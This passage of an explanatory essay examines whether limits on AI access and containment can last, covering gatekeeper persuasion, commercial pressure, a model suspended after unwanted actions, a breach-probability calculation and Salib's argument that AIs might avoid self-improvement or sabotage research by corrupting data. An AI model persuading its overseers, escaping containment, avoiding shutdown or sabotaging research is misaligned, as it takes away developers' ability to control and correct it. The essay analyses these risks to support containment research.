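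A fixed rule gives some protection against persuasion, because a gatekeeper with no authority to open the barrier cannot open it, however good the argument. The system would have to persuade the people who can change the rule, which is much harder if a change requires several people who never talk to the system. But those people will still read reports, which the system may have written if AI does much of the company's research.

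### Lifting the ban because access is useful

People may also grant access without any persuasion. The supplement argues that developers would not keep an AI boxed even if they could, because an AI that can read email and search the web earns more money, and that if one company held back, a more reckless competitor would take the lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same process inside organisations, where control is "given away, one delegation at a time".

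In a 2023 essay in *Time*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, listed four things that people had previously advised against doing with powerful AI. He wrote that the industry had already done all four. Practice in 2026 mostly departs further from that advice, with one partial exception.

| Do not … | Tegmark's reason | Practice by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
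| Teach it to code | Coding makes recursive self-improvement easier | Coding is a core skill, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code |
| Connect it to the internet | It could learn to manipulate people or gain power | Products routinely go online, but OpenAI trains its most advanced models offline and Anthropic has taken internal evaluations offline |
| Give it a public API | Malicious people could build it into their own programs | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell access this way |
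| Start an arms race | Competition rewards speed over safety | The race continues, though the heads of leading companies said in September that it was too fast |

Commercial pressure sustains the race. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic alone made agreements worth up to $517 billion for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs paying customers, who want models that can take actions.

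The list is weaker evidence about prohibitions than it first appears. Nobody had adopted its four items as binding rules, so companies had nothing to repeal. It shows what developers do when no rule stops them. The list also omits physical control.

The internet row also counts against the unqualified prediction that developers will not box their systems. Two leading companies revoked internet access, though only after incidents and only for some of their work. Whether their new rules last will be a better test than their adoption.

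Access seems to return faster when people need it more. After the July incident, OpenAI restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, while its ban on live internet access during training remains in place. Earlier that month, OpenAI had suspended access to an internal model that works for long periods, after the model took actions its users had not wanted. The company restored access once it had better monitoring. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This was a reasonable way to lift a restriction, but OpenAI was judging the evidence for restoring access that it wanted itself.

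Physical control may be the next kind of access that becomes hard to prohibit. Anthropic has begun a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for letting AI agents operate physical devices safely, with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. A ban would hardly affect developers today, but it will interrupt existing work once laboratories and factories rely on such agents, so its supporters have a good reason to seek it early.

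Individual researchers can also undo a ban. Babcock and colleagues warned that if containment software is awkward to use or incompatible with common tools, somebody will eventually break an important part of it to get work done. A slightly weaker barrier may therefore protect better if researchers are less likely to work around it.

### Can the defences keep up?

One reply is that better models also make better defenders. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. Babcock and colleagues found in 2017 that every major sandboxing product they examined had had a critical flaw in the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think any of them could contain a smarter-than-human system. But they assumed that human defenders would face a superhuman attacker. Defenders with equally good models, the source code and time to prepare may find the flaws first.

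A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what this depends on. Suppose a barrier starts with n flaws. Defenders find and fix each flaw with probability d before the system runs, and the system finds each remaining flaw with probability a. If all of these are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ⁿ

| Flaws at the start (n) | Share that defenders fix (d) | Chance that the system finds a remaining flaw (a) | Chance of a breach |
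|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 20 | 95% | 100% | 64% |
| 20 | 99% | 100% | 18% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 99% | 100% | 2% |

In the second row, the system has become twice as good at finding flaws and defenders miss half as many, so the risk stays the same. Better models on both sides reduce the risk only if the share of flaws that defenders miss falls faster than the system's skill at finding them rises. Starting with fewer flaws reduces the risk whatever happens to the other two numbers, which is why small, formally verified barriers are valuable.

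The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a self-improving component is the most capable system its developer has. Defenders would then have to test the barrier with older, weaker models, or ask the component to look for flaws in its own confinement and trust it to report them all. Developers can avoid some of this problem by building the barrier well before the component needs confining and keeping it as simple as possible. They can also leave some connections unbuilt, so that there are no flaws in them to find.

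Another reply is that limits can be worthwhile even if they eventually fail. Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is "not a long-term solution", but see it as a tool for testing AI systems while researchers develop more lasting protections, such as systems that learn what people value or accept correction. On this view, a ban that holds for three years is a success if researchers use the time to make progress on those protections. The fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulations suggests that training can improve behaviour while barriers are in place. The extra time is less useful if other developers do not observe the same limits, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July models soon.

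*Where are the red lines for AI?*, a 2022 forum post, argues that an AI that would be dangerous online is also dangerous offline, because somebody may connect it, just as dynamite is dangerous even with no lit match nearby. The post calls restricted access "inherently insecure" and would instead draw red lines around properties of the system, such as how well it understands its own place in the world. A commenter replied that dynamite has its full explosive power from the start, whereas a learning system may become dangerous through long interaction with the world. If so, withholding access both contains the danger and slows its growth. This seems plausible for skills that need practice on live targets, but much less plausible for coding, which a model can practise in a sandbox.

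### Would a system want to improve itself?

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that a capable system often would not use forbidden access to improve itself, because an improved version would threaten the original in the same way that a more capable AI threatens people. The discussion so far has assumed that it would.

Suppose a system learned during training to value bending wire into paper clips. It builds a more capable successor and rewards it for making paper clips. The successor discovers that casting them from molten metal is faster, and comes to value casting. The original values bending, so it has created a stronger competitor for the same metal. It could not solve this by copying its goals into the successor, because trained goals are spread across billions of numbers that neither people nor the system can read. Even an exact copy could be a rival if each version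 cares only about the wire it bends itself.

Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor with their own goals. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and aligning a successor is the hardest. If so, a system would see the risk before it could remove it, and would prefer to wait. Salib predicts that progress will pause at about human level, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

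People may not give AI systems a choice about whether to improve themselves. Salib concedes that humans might keep making AI more capable themselves, and that developers could do so using narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals. Existing self-improving components are much closer to these narrow systems than to the cautious agent Salib describes. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote itself because researchers had built a loop that prompted it to, and the experiment did not depend on its having any preference about a successor.

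The argument also gives little reason to relax limits on access. A system that treats its successors as a threat still has reasons to acquire money, avoid shutdown or break into other computers, and Salib expects such dangers to remain. He also suggests that AIs might sabotage human research to prevent stronger models, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. If he is right, developers have another reason to keep a component from accessing their tests and logs.

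### What evidence would decide

The most useful evidence about barriers would come from having successive generations of models attack the same simple, verified barrier, each with the source code and plenty of time. If breaches became rarer as the models and the defences improved, the case for lasting limits would be much stronger. A single breach of a barrier that was correctly installed and had no deliberate exceptions would be strong evidence against them. Investigators would have to distinguish such breaches from those caused by mistakes in setting up the barrier. METR may be able to do this for Anthropic's incidents, because its agreement with the company gives it wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks.

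Researchers could study persuasion by repeating Yudkowsky's bet with real models, larger stakes and published transcripts. The gatekeepers should be people who actually approve access at AI companies, and some requests should deserve approval, since otherwise a gatekeeper could pass the test by refusing everything, without showing judgement. If gatekeepers approved steadily more bad requests as the models became more capable, people who talk to a system should have no power to connect it to a network.

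Developers could also test Salib's prediction by asking a capable model to help build a successor with different goals, giving it an equally difficult task that poses no threat to it, and comparing the quality of the work. The prediction would gain support if models held back only on the successor task, and did so more as they became more capable. Equal effort on both tasks would suggest that current models, at least, have no motive to avoid building such a successor.

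Evidence on whether people give access away has to come from companies' own records. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how many decisions changed after somebody objected, and how long they take to build a system compared with checking it. For access bans, the equivalent would be a list of every exception requested, who approved it, and whether it ended. OpenAI and Anthropic could start with the rules that now keep some of their training and testing offline.
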